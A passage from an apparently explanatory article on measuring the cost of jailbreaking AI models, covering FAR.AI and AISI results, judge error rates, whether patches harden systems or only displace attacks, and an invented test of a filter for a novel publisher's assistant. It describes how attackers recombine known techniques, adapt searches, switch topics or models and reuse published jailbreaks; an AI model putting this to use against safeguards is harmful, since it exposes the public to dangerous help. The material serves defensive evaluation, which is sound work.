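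All these prices are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit but no skill in choosing combinations. They leave out the cost of building the toolkit. However, the expert's choices worked on Grok 77% of the time, so an attacker with that experience would usually need only one or two tries.

A jailbreak that gets harmful information from Grok in at least one area costs $58 on average. Neither the random search nor the expert found one for biology on Grok 4.5, so FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result when it describes $58 as enough to get harmful information in every area.

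### Why "held" doesn't mean unbreakable

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound on the average cost of finding a working combination by random search. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that work could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker would need about 333 tries on average, which would cost roughly $14,000. The bound applies only to attackers who choose at random from the same building blocks. Those blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, and a better method of choosing among them could be much cheaper.

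Timm and colleagues also excluded every attack that adapts to the target's replies, so theirs is a large test of attack variants. It would have excluded the attacks that Nasr and colleagues used to beat 12 defences.

The scoring was also strict. A combination that worked on 70% of requests in an area didn't count, though it could greatly help an attacker. In a sample checked by people, the automatic judges missed about 24% of real successes overall and 33% in biology. If they missed successes evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% and fail the test. Ten biology jailbreaks passed on the earlier Grok 4.3, so the misses can't be spread that evenly. But the lack of biology jailbreaks is still weaker evidence than the lack of cyber jailbreaks, because the judges missed 11% of successes in cyber.

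FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI found universal jailbreaks for both in cybersecurity. Part of the difference may be because OpenAI had fixed AISI's jailbreaks by the time FAR.AI ran its tests. The rest is probably because AISI's experts adapted their attacks. A system can therefore "hold" in FAR.AI's sense, by resisting a large collection of ready-made attacks, and still be jailbroken by a few experts who spend a day on it.

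Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that outside evaluators used to have about five weeks with a model before its release and now sometimes have as little as five days. That is long enough to find a jailbreak that takes seven hours, but hardly long enough for several rounds in which the developer fixes it and the testers attack the fix.

### Telling displacement from hardening

The success rate of the old attack can't settle the dispute, because both views predict that it will fall. What matters is the cost of the cheapest attack that still works. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it takes a reader five minutes to discover that the novel publisher's assistant will reveal the murderer in a diary, six minutes to discover the same about letters, and three hours to work out the trick with the alibis. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs of the routes still open, the attacker pays

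min(c₁, c₂, …).

A patch that completely blocks diary requests adds only one minute to the attacker's work, because the attacker can ask for a letter instead. If the next patch blocks letters, the time needed rises from six minutes to three hours. A series of patches can therefore seem only to move attackers from one method to another until the last quick method is blocked.

FAR.AI's results are good evidence that attackers can run out of easy ways round a fix. Fresh versions of known techniques often worked on Grok and Gemini, but none became a universal jailbreak on Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. This counts heavily against the strongest form of the displacement view, because if patches only moved attacks to new wordings, the fresh versions should have worked on every model.

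Ready-made attacks seem to have failed because broad defences accumulated, and fixes for reported jailbreaks were one part of those defences. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of improvement to several layers of defence combined. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were mostly single layers, but McKenzie and colleagues also broke through a stack of filters, so layering isn't always enough.

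Displacement can also happen between topics. When Grok 4.5 replaced Grok 4.3, the number of biology jailbreaks produced by the expert's combinations fell from ten to zero, but the numbers in the other four areas stayed about the same or rose. Biology became harder to jailbreak, but this would not have hindered an attacker willing to settle for explosives. A developer that measures only the area it has just fixed will see the improvement but miss the jailbreaks that remain elsewhere.

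Attackers can also switch models. If Anthropic makes Fable 5 very hard to jailbreak, someone who can get the same help from Grok only has to get past Grok's safeguards. Hardening one model therefore protects the public mainly against things that only that model can do. AISI argues that this is still worthwhile, because strong safeguards on the most capable systems delay the spread of dangerous abilities and give society time to prepare.

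Publishing a jailbreak can quickly undo the hardening of a system. A jailbreak may take seven hours to find, but anyone who reads about it can then use it in minutes, about as long as AISI's expert spent on the older of its two systems. Developers therefore need to learn about a jailbreak before it spreads, which is one purpose of Anthropic's public programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

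The claim that attackers are more likely to be caught has the least evidence behind it, since none of these measurements includes the risk that a provider closes the attacker's account. But a harder search does give the provider more forbidden requests to detect. FAR.AI's first stage sends 40 of them per combination. At the rates it found, a random search would send about 630 before finding a combination that works on Grok, and more than 13,000 on Fable 5, which a provider monitoring for such requests should notice.

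On balance, the evidence suggests that systems have become harder to jailbreak for people who reuse and recombine known techniques, at the companies that have invested most and on the topics those companies care about most. In the best-documented case, the time needed by experts who adapt their attacks has risen from minutes to hours, so they can still find a universal jailbreak within a day's work. To show more than that, a developer would need the same attackers, with the same tools and budget, to attack the system before and after each fix.

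### A worked test of one patch

The publisher of detective novels can do this on a small scale. The numbers in this example are invented. A reader has found that the assistant names the murderer when she asks for the victim's obituary. The publisher trains a filter on obituaries and on similar requests generated by a model. Before testing the filter, the publisher saves a copy of the unpatched system so that it can tell what the patch changed. It also decides what results would be good enough, so that it isn't tempted to lower its standards later.

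- **Replay.** A program sends the original message 300 times.
- **Held-out variants.** Someone who hasn't seen the filter's training data writes 60 new versions, and the program sends each ten times. A version counts as a leak if any of the ten answers names the murderer.
- **Adaptive search.** An attacking program gets a description of the defences and up to 500 messages to find a way to the name. It starts from scratch 20 times. The publisher uses the same program and limit for every version of the assistant.
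- **Harmless requests.** The program asks 500 ordinary questions and another 500 that resemble the jailbreak, such as what the victim did for a living. Every refusal is a false alarm.

| Invented result | No patch | First patch | Second patch | New model, same filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks in 300 replays | 210 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variants that leaked, of 60 | 45 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Searches that succeeded, of 20 | 20 | 13 | 14 | 19 |
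| Messages before half of all searches had succeeded | 12 | 240 | 210 | 35 |
| Ordinary questions refused, of 500 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Similar questions refused, of 500 | 5 | 60 | 12 | 13 |

The first patch stops the original message and makes the search 20 times as long, but the assistant now refuses 12% of harmless questions about the victim, above the 3% limit the publisher had set. The publisher adds harmless questions of this kind to the filter's training data and runs the whole test again, because a more lenient filter could let the jailbreak back in. If it had also trained the filter on the six variants that leaked, it would have needed new variants for the second test.

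The second patch keeps most of the protection and cuts false alarms to 2.4%. The reported message now almost certainly works less than 1% of the time, and finding another route takes about 210 messages instead of 12. The secret still isn't safe, because 14 of the 20 searches got the name. Whether 210 messages is enough depends on what else the publisher does. If it suspends accounts after 50 blocked messages, and the filter blocks most failed attempts, a typical attacker will need four or five accounts.

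The fourth row counts the unsuccessful searches as longer than 500 messages. If the publisher left them out, as Nasr and colleagues did in their medians, a patch that stopped all but the quickest searches could seem to make attacks faster.

Three months later, the publisher moves to a newer model without changing the filter. The replays still find nothing. One more variant leaks than before, which could easily be chance. But 19 searches now succeed, and half of all the searches succeed within 35 messages. Perhaps the new model can interpret disguised requests that the old one couldn't. If the publisher had rerun only the obituary request, it would have concluded that the patch worked as well as before.

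The publisher should therefore repeat the full test after any change to the model, the system prompt or the filter, even a change made for unrelated reasons, and should run it on the version that readers will use. For example, after AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify the final set because the version it received had a configuration problem.

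Each run of the publisher's test takes at most 11,900 messages, 10,000 of them for the adaptive search. Cutting the search would save the most money, but only the search detected the new model's weakness. The publisher would do better to run ten searches and 100 replays than 300 replays and no search.
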